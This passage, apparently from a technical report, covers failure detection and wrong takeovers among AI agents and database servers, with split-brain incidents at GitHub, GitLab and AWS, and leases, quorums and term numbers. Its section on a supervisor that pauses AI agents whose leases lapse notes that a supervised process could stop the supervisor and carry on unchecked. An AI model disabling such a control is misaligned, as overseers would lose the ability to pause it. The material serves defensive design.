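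The formula also relies on the bell curve. For a week, Hayashibara and colleagues sent about ten heartbeats per second from a computer in Switzerland to one in Japan. Neither computer failed, so every suspicion was false. The network lost about 0.4% of the messages, often many in a row, and the longest run of losses lasted about two minutes. According to the formula, a threshold of 8 should produce a false suspicion only once in 100 million heartbeats, but single lost messages still caused suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12. One lost message doubles the gap between heartbeats, and after a series of regular heartbeats, a doubled gap is almost impossible under a bell curve.

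The detector still did about as well as the best alternative tested. It did slightly better than Chen and colleagues' method at settings that favour speed and slightly worse at settings that favour caution.

Programmers use phi accrual detectors widely. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a toolkit for building distributed programs, implements the same formula, and Phan-Ba reports that Facebook chose this type of detector for its Cassandra database. Hazelcast's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector* documentation explains that the detector waits longer before suspecting a member when the network becomes slow or unreliable. The drawback is that it also takes longer to suspect an agent that slows down gradually before crashing.

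### Asking others to check

SWIM, a method that computers use to keep track of which members of a group are alive, has A ask other members about S before suspecting it. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe how it works. Applied to the billing fleet, with the default times of their own implementation, a check goes like this:

1. A sends S a short message, a "ping", and waits half a second for an answer.
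2. If none comes, A asks B and R to ping S and pass on any answer.
3. If A has still heard nothing at the end of the one-second round, it marks S as suspected and spreads the suspicion by attaching it to other messages.
4. When S learns of the suspicion, it sends out a denial. If no denial reaches A in time, A declares S failed.

When a member denies an accusation that it has failed, its denial carries a number that only that member can raise, so an old accusation cannot override it. Each member checks only one other member per round, so the number of messages it handles doesn't grow with the group. This makes the method practical for large groups. Dadgar and colleagues at the software company HashiCorp knew of groups with more than 6,000 members.

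Step 2 protects S from a false accusation when its link to A is broken, and step 4 gives S time to answer if it is slow. But both steps assume that A handles its own messages promptly. If A is overloaded, answers from S, B and R may all go unread while A's timers run out. A then accuses a healthy S and spreads the accusation.

Dadgar and colleagues reproduced this problem on 100 virtual machines by overloading some of them for five minutes. Overloading just one caused some false alarms about healthy machines. When four were overloaded, there were hundreds of cases in which one healthy machine declared that another healthy machine had failed.

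### Doubting oneself first

Lifeguard, their extension of SWIM, makes a member consider that it may be the one at fault. It changes SWIM in three ways.

The first is a score from 0 to 8 that each member keeps for its own health. A's score rises by one when its ping gets no answer, when it has to deny a suspicion that it has failed, or when B fails to reach S and doesn't report back to A as it should. The score falls by one after each successful check. A multiplies its normal waiting time by the score plus one, so at the maximum score it waits 4.5 seconds for an answer instead of half a second.

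The second change is that A starts with a long wait for a denial and shortens it each time another member independently reports the same suspicion. In a group of 128, with the most cautious settings that Dadgar and colleagues tested, A would wait about 63 seconds if nobody else suspected S. One supporting report would cut this to 37 seconds, a second to 21 and a third to the minimum of about 10.5. If A isn't receiving messages properly, it won't receive these reports either, so its wait stays long.

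Finally, any member that pings S must tell it about the suspicion in that same ping, which lets S deny it sooner.

To test Lifeguard, Dadgar and colleagues ran 128 members and repeatedly paused the messages of up to 32 of them, for anywhere from a fraction of a second to more than half a minute. All the false alarms in these results are about members they had not paused. The detection times come from a second set of runs with one pause each.

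| | SWIM | SWIM with Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 339,002 | 5,193 |
| False alarms raised by members without pauses | 1,326 | 25 |
| Median time to first detection | 12.44 s | 12.45 s |
| Detection time in the slowest 0.1% of cases | at least 19.40 s | at least 21.20 s |
| Messages sent | 435 million | 481 million |

False alarms fell by more than 98%, while the median detection time barely changed. HashiCorp was testing its own software, and real overload is messier than a pause of fixed length. But the improvement is large, and the test on overloaded machines supports this result. In that test, Lifeguard caused no false alarms until 16 of the 100 machines were overloaded.

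The table also shows that when one SWIM member wrongly declared another dead, the accuser was itself paused in more than 99.6% of cases.

AI agents could make the same mistake. Suppose A has just finished a 15-minute model call, during which it read no messages. By A's clock, S is long overdue, but S's message may be waiting in A's inbox. A should read its inbox before concluding that S has failed, and should especially doubt that conclusion if everyone else also seems silent.

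### How long live agents stay silent

Lifeguard can help when the accuser is slow, but it doesn't help A estimate how long a healthy S might need for a piece of work. For AI agents, this estimate is often the harder problem. A turn is the work an agent does between one message and the next. Suppose the others suspect an agent whenever a turn takes longer than some limit.

Even a generous limit leads to frequent mistakes in a large fleet. If 100 agents each complete 50 turns an hour, and only 0.1% of turns exceed the limit, then about five of the fleet's 5,000 turns each hour cause a false suspicion. Each agent is falsely suspected only about once every 20 hours. With 10,000 agents, there would be about 500 false suspicions an hour.

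The benefit of a longer limit depends on how common very long turns are. A second illustration compares two fleets that both average three minutes per turn.

In one fleet, turn lengths follow an exponential distribution, so a turn is equally likely to end in the next minute however long it has already lasted. The share of turns longer than *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/3). In the other fleet, turn lengths follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 and a minimum of one minute. The share longer than *t* minutes is *t*^(−1.5), so many turns are short and a few are extremely long.

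| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Turns longer than 15 minutes | 0.67% | 1.7% |
| Turns longer than an hour | about 2 in a billion | 0.2% |
| Chance that a turn already 15 minutes long will exceed an hour | about 3 in 10 million | 1 in 8 |
| Limit that one turn in a million exceeds | 41 minutes | about a week |

A one-hour timeout almost eliminates false suspicions in the exponential fleet, but 100 agents in the Pareto fleet, each taking 20 turns an hour, would still produce about four every hour. A Pareto-fleet agent that has been silent for 15 minutes will need another 30 minutes, on average, to finish.

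Measurements of real agents look much more like the Pareto fleet. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures on how long Claude Code works without human intervention. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, at least 60 times the median. That ratio is 10 in an exponential distribution and 63 in the Pareto distribution above. These two points are very hard to reconcile with an exponential distribution, though they don't determine the shape of the curve.

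Agents' tool calls show a similar pattern. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, found that 4.9% of Claude's tool calls took more than a minute and that these accounted for 92% of the time it spent on tools. If call durations followed an exponential distribution with the same share over a minute, those calls would account for only about 20% of the time. Calls that could take minutes included starting another agent and asking the user a question. *Raincheck* (2026) reports that the median call in the same project took 0.3 seconds and that one in a hundred took about three minutes or more.

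Other studies also found that running times vary widely. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found long, heavy-tailed running times across ten agent applications, meaning that extreme values were much more common than in a bell curve. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), the longest commands that agents ran took about a thousand times as long as the shortest.

This is a problem for fixed limits, and also for phi detectors that use turn lengths as their data. A Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5 has infinite variance, so A's estimate of the variance would never settle, and one exceptionally long turn could change it drastically.

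Limits also go out of date. If the slowest Claude Code turns followed the Pareto curve, the share exceeding a 25-minute limit would have risen from one in a thousand in October 2025 to more than two in a thousand by January 2026. Agents have since taken on longer tasks, so a limit set then is probably much too short today.

Still, an agent can take a very long turn without doing productive work. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), the 95th-percentile request time was up to 6.6 times the median, mainly because some agents kept calling the model and their tools without making progress. A timeout on the whole task would catch these agents, along with some productive ones.

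### Agents that answer but do no work

S could avoid most false suspicions by sending heartbeats during its turns. However, A would then learn less from each heartbeat.

An AI agent consists of a model, which often runs on a provider's servers, and an ordinary program that sends text to the model, runs tools and handles messages. The program sends the heartbeat, and it can keep doing so while the model call hangs, the model repeats the same failed step, or the model produces nonsense. A heartbeat every ten seconds therefore shows that the program is running and the network works, but it is very weak evidence that the model is working properly.

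Engineers call it a gray failure when a component answers health checks but does no useful work. *MeshHeal* defines the term somewhat more broadly, to include agents that still do their tasks but have become persistently worse at them. Possible causes are a corrupted or overfull context (the text the model is working from), outdated memory, broken tools and a change of the underlying model. A single wrong answer doesn't count, since healthy agents also make mistakes.

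The Agent Status Protocol, the draft standard by Gosmar and colleagues, starts with an ordinary timeout. Each agent announces how often it will send heartbeats, from once a second to once every five minutes. If the status server receives nothing for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent unreachable, and it removes that label as soon as the agent sends anything. The factor of 2.5 allows for one lost heartbeat and some delay.

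The draft adds two measures to detect gray failures. The heartbeat should come from the agent's main work loop, because a separate part of the program can keep reporting that the agent is healthy while the main loop is stuck. An agent can also include a progress counter that it raises after each completed step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. If the agent has a task in progress but the counter doesn't rise within a time set for that agent, the server marks the agent as "stalled". Tasks that are waiting for approval or for another agent don't trigger this label.

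Heartbeats and the progress counter both have weaknesses. If a model call blocks the main loop, the heartbeats stop too. Even at the longest permitted interval, the server would declare the agent unreachable after 12.5 minutes, so the program must be able to send heartbeats while it waits for the model. The progress counter measures only activity. The agents that caused the longest delays in *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* kept completing model and tool calls, so their counters would have kept rising. The draft's optional maximum task duration would catch them, but it brings back the problem of choosing a time limit.

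A program can count an agent's steps, but deciding whether they are making progress takes judgement. Gas Town, a system for running many coding agents, assigns that decision to another AI agent. *MeshHeal* has agents score each other's work. Another agent with the relevant ability rates each result three times, and the system uses the median. If the median is low or the three ratings differ widely, two reviewers discuss the result and, if they also find it poor, help to write a replacement. This protects the current task before anyone knows whether the agent that produced the result is failing.

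The system also compares each agent's recent scores with those of healthy neighbours on the same kind of task. An agent that falls clearly behind first gets closer review, then loses its ordinary work. It can still pass on messages, and it occasionally receives a test task to check whether it has recovered.

The developers tested the design with six agents on three sets of benchmark questions, arranging the tasks so that each needed at least two agents. After 252 tasks, they switched two agents from a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, to a very weak one, Llama-3.2-1B. The two agents still answered every message in the correct format, so a heartbeat detector would have reported no failure.

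Over the next 252 tasks, the system got 83.9% of answers right and used about 51,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per task. The best competing system reached 80.7% with 115,000 tokens. Another competitor routed every task through a manager, which was one of the two weakened agents. That system's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 42.4%, although its manager would still have passed any ordinary health check.

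Peer review detects failures slowly. In a separate run where agents failed and recovered at different times, the system needed an average of about 8 tasks to isolate one weakened agent and 12 to isolate the other. After the developers restored the strong model, both agents needed about 45 tasks to return to normal work. At eight minutes a task, about the median in *AgentCgroup*, isolating an agent would take one to two hours, and its return to normal work would take about six.

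Comparing agents with their neighbours also prevented false alarms. With a different pair of models, the system isolated all four healthy agents when it used a fixed minimum score, and two of them when it used a standard statistical test for detecting changes. When it compared agents with their neighbours, it isolated no healthy agents and still found both weakened ones.

The weak model was fairly easy to detect in these tests because its work scored 0.08 on average, against 0.89 for healthy agents. The method also needs healthy peers for comparison, and in these tests at least two thirds of the agents always kept their strong model. Many real fleets run entirely on one model. If a problem at that model's provider degrades its output, all the agents get worse together and none falls behind the others.

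## When two machines both act as the one in charge

Wrong takeovers are an old problem in databases, and several companies have published detailed accounts of theirs. A large database usually runs on several servers. One of them, the primary, accepts writes (changes to the data). The others, the replicas, copy those changes and handle most requests to read data. If the primary crashes, a program promotes a replica to replace it, which engineers call a failover.

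Companies automate failovers because automated failovers usually work, and the incidents below are exceptions. GitHub, which hosts code for programmers, reported in *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (2018) that a failover caused 10 to 13 seconds of outage in most cases and up to 25 seconds in extreme ones.

### What counts as split-brain

Split-brain occurs when two or more systems act in a role meant for one. GitHub defines the database version as two servers that both act as the primary and accept writes independently, without detecting each other.

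A network partition causes split-brain only if machines on both sides of it act in the same role, and they don't have to. *The Network is Reliable* (Bailis and Kingsbury, 2014) describes what happened at PagerDuty, a service that alerts engineers to faults, when the connections between its sites degraded in April 2013. Its dispatch system could no longer assemble a quorum, the number of members that must agree before a decision counts, so it stopped sending messages. PagerDuty was down for 18 minutes, but it never had two dispatchers acting at once.

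Split-brain can also occur on a healthy network. Bailis and Kingsbury report that in Elasticsearch, a search database, the primary server sometimes paused so long to reclaim memory that the other servers declared it dead and elected a second primary.

If the old primary has really stopped, the only harm a failover may do is lose recent data. Suppose the primary has accepted 100 orders, and the replica has copied 95 of them when the primary dies. The promoted replica continues from order 95, and the last five orders are lost. Sivko (2026), in *Reproducing split brain on CloudNativePG*, points out that the remaining history is still valid, only shorter. In a split-brain, the old primary is still alive and accepts orders 101 to 110, while the new one gives the numbers 96 to 105 to other customers' orders. A single database could not have produced both histories, and a program can't simply merge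 them.

*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan, Takruri and colleagues, 2018) describes a failure in the data-processing system MapReduce that only duplicates work. A resource manager loses contact with the program in charge of a job, although that program can still reach its workers. The manager treats the program as failed and starts another, so the customer gets two results. The duplication ends when both copies finish, whereas two primaries can create new conflicts for as long as both accept writes.

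### A 43-second break at GitHub

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, during work to replace failing optical equipment, GitHub's main East Coast data centre lost its connection to the company's network hub for 43 seconds. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains how this led to 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service.

GitHub's failover program ran as several copies in different places, and a majority of them had to agree before it could promote a new primary. The copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud could reach each other but not the main data centre. They formed a majority, treated the primaries in that data centre as lost, and began promoting West Coast servers to replace them. The old primaries were unreachable but still running, and they held a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West Coast.

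When the connection came back, GitHub's applications immediately started sending writes to the new primaries. Each coast now had writes that the other lacked, though the number on the East Coast was small. GitHub reports 954 such writes on one of its busiest clusters (groups of servers that share a database) but gives no total.

Alerts started within two minutes. By 23:02, the engineers had found that the failover program listed only West Coast servers. By the time they looked for a way to move the primary role back, the new primaries had taken in nearly 40 minutes of users' data. The engineers decided to keep that data and leave the role on the West Coast for the time being, although East Coast applications could not work properly when most of their database calls had to cross the country.

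They then restored several terabytes from backups, which took hours, and let the East Coast servers catch up. The primaries were back in the East at 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of replicas were still hours behind, so users saw outdated information until the afternoon. GitHub had also paused its automatic notifications to other companies' software, and more than five million had built up. About 200,000 expired and were lost before anyone noticed. GitHub finished clearing the backlog at 23:03.

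GitHub's analysis shows that the two histories diverged, but it doesn't show that both coasts accepted writes at the same moment, though they may well have. Four months earlier, GitHub had warned that applications inside a cut-off data centre could keep writing to the primary there, and that avoiding split-brain altogether had a very high operational cost.

Much of the damage also came from the primary role moving to the other side of the continent. The failover program's configuration allowed this, but GitHub had never checked whether its applications could work with a primary that far away. Afterwards, GitHub planned to forbid promotions across regions.

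### Weak evidence for a takeover

The data centre really was cut off in October 2018, but *GitHub availability this week* (GitHub, 2012) describes an earlier incident in which GitHub replaced a primary that was only busy.

On 10 September 2012, a change to the structure of the main database put so much load on the primary that it failed its health checks. The failover software treated this as a crash, stopped the database on that server and made another server the primary. The new primary was slow because it had little data in memory yet, so it failed the same checks, and the software made the first server the primary again. An engineer then switched off the health checks and automatic failover.

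As a side effect, this intervention stopped the standby server from switching to the right primary, and the next morning a developer noticed that the standby was returning wrong results. The engineer turned the automation back on to correct this. Part of the cluster software crashed in the process, and the third server and the other two began ignoring most of each other's messages. GitHub had configured the cluster to act only with a majority, but both sides started an election anyway. The election between the pair failed, and the third server, which was alone and out of date, became primary at 8:19.

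Staff recognised the problem and powered that server off at 8:26, which took the whole site down. In the seven minutes before that, the ID numbers it gave new records no longer matched those in a second data store. Some users' events appeared on other people's dashboards, and outsiders could open 16 private code repositories.

GitHub wrote that anyone on its operations team would have answered "a resounding no" if asked whether to carry out these failovers. From then on, only staff could start a failover of that database.

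GitLab's *PostgreSQL Split Brain* records a takeover on even weaker evidence. GitLab is another site that hosts code. At 01:00 UTC, one of its standby servers tried to look up the network address of the primary and failed, so it restarted as a primary itself. A failed lookup may mean only that something is wrong with the lookup service, and the real primary was still running. GitLab had switched on automatic failover earlier that week and identified it as the cause of the split-brain. (The timeline gives the date as 8 January 2017, probably a new-year slip for 2018.)

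The first alert, at 01:08, was only for a replica that had fallen behind. The engineer on call did not discover the split-brain until 01:30. At 01:41, GitLab put up a maintenance page to prevent further writes. By then, the site may have been serving stale data for 41 minutes. Rebuilding the two standby servers took until 03:50.

### Two servers that shut each other down

In 2012, GitHub's file servers worked in pairs, with one server active and the other on standby, and exchanged heartbeats. To prevent split-brain, a standby server that stopped receiving heartbeats had to cut its partner's power before it became active. Engineers call this method STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head".

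GitHub's *Downtime last Saturday* (2012) describes how the method failed on 22 December that year. The failure began with a similar misjudgement between two paired network switches. To collect diagnostic data, GitHub's network vendor stopped a program on one of them. The other switch received no heartbeat for five seconds but detected that the link between them was still live. Under its rules, this meant that its partner was running in an inconsistent state, so it left the pair and started working alone. Almost no traffic passed between the servers for about 90 seconds while the network re-established its connections.

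The network froze for longer than the file servers' heartbeat timeout, so many of the servers moved to take over and sent orders to cut their partners' power. The frozen network failed to deliver some of these orders. When it recovered, both servers in some pairs were set to be active, and they shut each other down.

The two servers in a pair had the same evidence, and neither could ask a third party which of them should be in charge. Bailis and Kingsbury write that when two machines lose contact, neither can ever reliably declare itself primary.

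Restarting the servers took more than five hours. Staff first had to find out which server in each pair had been active, because only that one was sure to have the latest files. They could usually tell from the central logs. When they couldn't, they started one server without its file service and read that server's logs. GitHub decided to suspend automatic failover on its file servers before any future change to the network switches, "no matter how minor".

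### An old plan applied late at Amazon

An agent can also do damage by acting on a permission that was valid before it paused. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives an example. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and many of its other services depend on DynamoDB, a database service.

To find DynamoDB, programs look up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. At AWS, one program regularly writes a new plan for these directory entries. Three workers in separate locations, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. They work independently so that the service can survive the loss of any one of them. Late on 19 October 2025, this happened:

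1. The first Enactor picked up a plan and checked that it was newer than the one in force. It made this check only once, at the start.
2. It then ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several entries. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans.
3. The second Enactor picked up one of the newer plans and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
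5. The second Enactor, which had finished its updates, ran a clean-up that deleted very old plans. One of them was the plan that the first Enactor had just put into effect.

The main entry was now empty, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The deletion also left the system in a state where none of the three Enactors could apply another plan, and staff had to repair it by hand.

Amazon meant the Enactors to run side by side, and none of them had replaced another, so this was not split-brain in the strict sense. But the first Enactor was like a primary that resumes after a long pause. It was allowed to act when it checked, and it could not detect that this had changed. A second check at the moment of writing would probably have stopped it.

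Staff restored the directory entries in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half, partly because other automatic systems drew wrong conclusions from the outage. AWS manages its physical servers through leases, and renewing them required DynamoDB. Leases lapsed on working servers, and AWS could not start new virtual machines on them. After DynamoDB returned, there were so many leases to re-establish that attempts timed out before finishing, and the system had to start them again. Engineers needed about three hours to break this loop.

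Then AWS's health checks began to fail on some healthy load balancers, the machines that spread traffic over many servers. The checks failed because AWS had put new virtual machines into service before their network settings had reached them. The system removed the affected load balancers from service, put them back when they passed the next check, and removed them again. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered automatic failovers that took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic failovers, and all the healthy machines returned to service.

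### How long a replaced primary kept writing

After a real outage, it is often impossible to tell how much the old primary did once its replacement had taken over. Nikolay Sivko of Coroot, a monitoring software company, measured this in a July 2026 test.

Sivko used CloudNativePG, a program that runs PostgreSQL databases and automatically replaces failed primaries. The database used default settings and had one primary and two replicas, each on its own machine. Three client programs kept adding posts to a table. Like many applications, each opened one connection and kept using it. The clients recorded every write the database confirmed in a ledger outside the test system. Sivko then cut the primary off from its replicas and from the software that manages it, but not from the clients.

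CloudNativePG has a safeguard for this situation. A primary that can reach neither its managers nor any replica fails a health check and has to shut down. The order to shut down came 34 seconds after the cut, and CloudNativePG promoted a replica four seconds later. But the old primary confirmed its last write 215 seconds after the cut, 177 seconds after the promotion. By default, a primary shutting down refuses new connections but gives existing clients up to 180 seconds to finish. These clients never finished, and because they got no errors, they had no reason to reconnect and find the new primary.

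The two servers actually took writes at the same time for 99 seconds. This happened only because Sivko restarted one client during the test, and that client connected to the new primary. Restarts like this are routine, so the 177 seconds are the better measure of the risk.

When the network came back, the database software rewound the old primary to the point where the histories had split and discarded everything after it. After the split, clients had been told that 1,472 writes were safe. Of these, 619 were still there unchanged, 291 were missing, and 562 had post numbers that now belonged to a different client's post. A link to one of those 562 posts would open the other client's post without an error message. All three servers reported that they were healthy and the database logs contained no errors, so the damage was visible only in the ledger.

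Sivko repeated the test with settings that made the old primary drop its clients at once and delayed the promotion by 30 seconds.

| | Default settings | Changed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Old primary's last write, after the cut | 215 s | 34 s |
| New primary's first write, after the cut | 117 s | 92 s |
| Time during which both took writes | 99 s | 0 s |
| Confirmed writes that went missing | 291 | 21 |
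| Confirmed writes whose number went to another client | 562 | 109 |

Even without any overlap between the two primaries, 130 confirmed writes were lost or replaced, because the old primary spent 34 seconds accepting writes that never reached a replica. So stopping the old primary before the new one starts is not enough.

The 177-second figure applies to one product and to clients that never disconnect, which is close to the worst case under these settings. Applications that reconnect often would leave the old primary sooner, but some would then connect to the new primary while others were still writing to the old one.

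### How often networks break

Partitions are common enough that operators of a large fleet should expect them. Bailis and Kingsbury collected figures from several big networks. One, which connects research and education sites across California, had more than 500 partitions in five years, or about two a week. The median partition lasted 2.7 minutes when software caused it and 32 minutes when hardware did, and 5% of those caused by hardware lasted more than 3.7 days. Google's Chubby, a service that programs use to agree on which of them holds a role, had 61 outages in 700 days, but only nine lasted longer than 30 seconds.

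A failure detector with a 30-second timeout would not have reacted to most of the Chubby outages. On the California network, it would have had to wait half an hour to outlast even the median hardware failure.

Redundant equipment helps less than one might expect. In several Microsoft data centres, about 41 network links failed per day, and redundancy improved median traffic during failures by only 43%. *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* (Meza, 2018) cites a count of 597 publicly reported outages of web and cloud services from 2009 to 2015. Network incidents contributed to 15% of them.

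Alquraan and colleagues examined 136 failures that network breakdowns caused in 25 widely used systems, including databases, file systems and job schedulers. The cases came from developers' bug reports, published tests and the team's own experiments. About 80% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that they crashed the system or broke one of its guarantees. In 90%, users got no error or warning. In 21%, the damage remained after the network recovered.

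Leader election was the weakest point and played a part in 40% of the failures. The most common flaw in elections was an overlap between the old leader and the new one, which accounts for about 31 of the 136 cases by the study's percentages. Fifteen of the systems already chose leaders by majority vote, which does not by itself stop the old leader from acting as leader.

Developers of several systems assumed that an unreachable machine had stopped. In the database HBase, for example, a coordinator assigns data to servers. If the coordinator loses contact with a server, it treats the server as crashed and hands its logs to other servers. But the server may still be running and may open a new log that the coordinator doesn't detect. Every change recorded in that log is then lost.

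About 29% of the failures came from partial partitions, in which two groups of machines cannot reach each other but a third can reach both. In one case, the database MongoDB had two servers and a third machine that only voted in elections. When the two servers lost contact with each other, the second won an election with the voter's support, and the first stepped down as leader. But the first server could not reach the new leader, so it called another election and won. The role moved back and forth until the network recovered. In *Understanding Partial Network Partitioning*, Alfatafta, Alkhatib and colleagues studied failures of this kind in 12 systems and found them catastrophic and easy to trigger.

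### Short breaks and long repairs

GitHub's 2018 repair took about 2,000 times as long as the break that caused it, and its file servers took at least 200 times as long to recover as the network freeze lasted. One reason is that programs can hand over a role in seconds, but people usually have to find out what each machine did and decide which version to keep. Often they can do this only while the service is down or restricted.

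People also tend to discover the problem late, because its symptoms set off the alarms. GitLab's first alert was about a slow replica. Freistil IT, a hosting company in Bailis and Kingsbury's survey, learned of a split in its file storage when a customer called about images missing from a website.

Reconnecting can do further damage if the old leader hasn't detected that it was replaced. Bailis and Kingsbury describe a MongoDB primary that lost contact with its two replicas, rejoined two hours later, and undid everything its successor had written in the meantime. In a case from Alquraan and colleagues, an old leader in the messaging system RabbitMQ received an instruction to become a follower. It started acting as a follower but did not stop acting as leader, and the whole system froze.

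Reconnecting can cause trouble even when no takeover has happened. In July 2013, Twilio, which sends text messages and calls for other businesses, kept the same primary billing database when a network partition cut it off from its replicas, so the data stayed consistent. But when the connection returned, all the replicas requested a full copy at once and overloaded the primary. When staff restarted the primary, it loaded the wrong configuration. All account balances then appeared to be zero, and the billing system repeatedly charged customers' credit cards, overcharging about 1.1% of customers.

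In most of these incidents, the automatic response did more harm than the original fault. GitHub's engineers turned off automatic failover in September 2012 and decided in December to suspend it during network changes. Amazon's engineers turned off automatic failover for load balancers during the outage and later disabled the DNS automation worldwide.

But doing without automatic takeovers has drawbacks too. Bailis and Kingsbury also report a network chip that stopped accepting incoming data but could still send. The primary server with this chip could not answer any requests, but its heartbeats kept reaching the standby server, so the standby never took over. The service was down for five hours. By June 2018, GitHub had returned to automatic failover for its databases, with a design that required a majority.

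### Famous incidents as evidence

Companies usually write public reports about outages that customers noticed, so these cases are weak evidence of how often takeovers go wrong. A mistaken failover that lasts ten seconds and loses no data rarely gets a report. Repairs therefore probably took far longer, relative to the original break, in these cases than in a typical one. GitHub appears so often here partly because it publishes unusually detailed accounts, and its failures are not necessarily worse than other companies'.

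The systematic studies have a similar problem. Alquraan and colleagues left out both bug reports that developers had marked as minor and failures that an ordinary crash could also cause. One of their search terms was "split-brain", which probably increased the share of cases with two leaders. Their 80% is the share of catastrophic cases among serious failures already attributed to partitions, not the chance that a partition will cause a catastrophe. Bailis and Kingsbury call most of their stories anecdotal and note that engineers at some large financial firms rarely, if ever, see a partition.

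The reports are also biased in the other direction, since a company can't report a split-brain it never detected. Most of the failures in Alquraan and colleagues' study produced no warning, and Sivko's damaged database passed all its health checks. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The incidents show in detail how a wrong takeover unfolds, but they cannot provide a rate that a fleet operator could use to decide how long to wait.

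## How leases, numbered terms and fencing limit a wrong takeover

Because false suspicions are unavoidable, designers try to make them harmless. If an agent wrongly takes over from a peer or overseer, the damage depends largely on what the replaced system can still do. Designers limit what it can do with majority votes, permissions that expire, numbers that show who took over last, and forced shutdown. Each method depends on an assumption that can fail, so most systems combine several.

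### Majority votes

Suppose five small servers elect the orchestrator of the billing fleet, with a quorum of three. If a network partition leaves two servers with S and three with A, only A's side can appoint an orchestrator. Two candidates can't both win the same election, because any two groups of three out of five share at least one server, and each server has only one vote. In general, two quorums of *q* out of *n* members share at least 2*q* − *n* members.

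A majority vote can elect two leaders in the same term if a server loses the record of its vote. Suppose servers 1, 2 and 3 in a group of five vote for S, but server 3 crashes before saving its vote to disk. After restarting, it can vote for A together with servers 4 and 5, which gives both candidates a majority. Servers therefore have to save each vote to disk before they send it.

A compromised server could also vote for both candidates on purpose. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that supervises AI agents on supercomputers and uses larger quorums to guard against this. Its voters are called coordinators.

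| Voters | Simple majority | Voters that can be down | Metere's quorum | Voters that can be down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

In one of Metere's tests, two of four coordinators signed contradictory decisions. No contradictory decision took effect, and the system expelled both coordinators. In another test, two coordinators refused to support the honest ones. The system could no longer decide anything, and all 16 programs it was supervising paused.

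A vote doesn't stop the old holder from acting, as several of the database failures showed. On his blog, aphyr, the engineer Kyle Kingsbury describes the same problem in Redis Sentinel, a group of programs that choose a new primary when a Redis database loses its old one. The old primary's clients keep writing to it during a partition, and when the network recovers, the Sentinels overwrite its data with the new primary's.

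### Leases that end first at the holder

If S holds its role under a lease and doesn't renew it in time, S has to stop, even if it has heard nothing about a vote. A may take over only after the lease expires. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. With leases, crashes and lost messages make the system slower but not incorrect, and short leases keep the delay small. If S crashes just after renewing a one-minute lease, its role stays empty for about a minute.

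S and the voters measure the lease on separate clocks, so the design must ensure that S stops before the voters treat the role as free. Suppose S sends a renewal request at 12:00:00 for a 60-second lease. The voters receive it at 12:00:02 and count from then, so they treat the role as free at 12:01:02. Their answer reaches S at 12:00:20. If S counted 60 seconds from the answer, it would continue until 12:01:20, and A could already have been orchestrator for 18 seconds. If S counts from when it sent the request, it stops at 12:01:00. A slow answer then only shortens the time S can use. Metere's system uses this rule and subtracts a safety margin.

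The margin is needed because clocks run at slightly different speeds. Suppose a clock that measures *t* seconds may really take anywhere between *t*(1 − ε) and *t*(1 + ε). In the worst case, S's clock is slow and the voters' clocks are fast. With a lease of length *L* and a margin *m*, S stops in time if

(*L* − *m*)(1 + ε) ≤ *L*(1 − ε), which means *m* ≥ 2ε*L*/(1 + ε).

A 60-second lease needs a margin of 1.2 seconds if clocks are up to 1% off, and 10.9 seconds if they are up to 10% off. These margins don't cover clocks that jump. An ordinary system clock can jump by minutes when someone corrects it, so leases should use a monotonic clock, which only runs forward.

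Even with perfect clocks, S has to stop in time. Checking its lease just before each write doesn't guarantee this, as Martin Kleppmann (2016), a researcher on distributed systems, explains. S's program can freeze between the check and the write, for example because of memory clean-up, a slow disk or an overloaded processor. The write can also leave on time and then spend a minute in the network. The database HBase used to have this bug, and the program at Amazon that checked a plan once and applied it much later had a similar flaw.

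In Metere's design, a separate supervisor program, rather than the leaseholder, checks each process's lease ten times a second and pauses the process if the lease has lapsed. When a new lease arrives, the process continues where it stopped, so a false alarm delays the process but usually loses no work.

In one test, 16 AI agents ran physics simulations under ten-second leases. Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, which left too few to renew any lease. All 16 agents and their running simulations paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later. The pause lasted about ten seconds, and no agent sent its model a new request during that time. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators came back. The test ran on one machine, without a real network. Metere's company sells the security device that the full design relies on.

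By default, the supervisor runs under the same user account as the process it supervises, so that process could stop it and continue without a lease. If the whole machine freezes, the supervisor freezes too, and when both resume, the process may have a fraction of a second to act before the next check.

### Term numbers

A term number rises each time a role passes to a new agent. Suppose S was orchestrator in term 7 and A takes over in term 8. Every instruction carries its sender's term number, and every agent records the highest number it has received. If S resumes and sends B a task marked 7 after B has received an instruction marked 8, B ignores the task and can tell S that it has been replaced. If B hasn't heard from A yet, it will still obey S.

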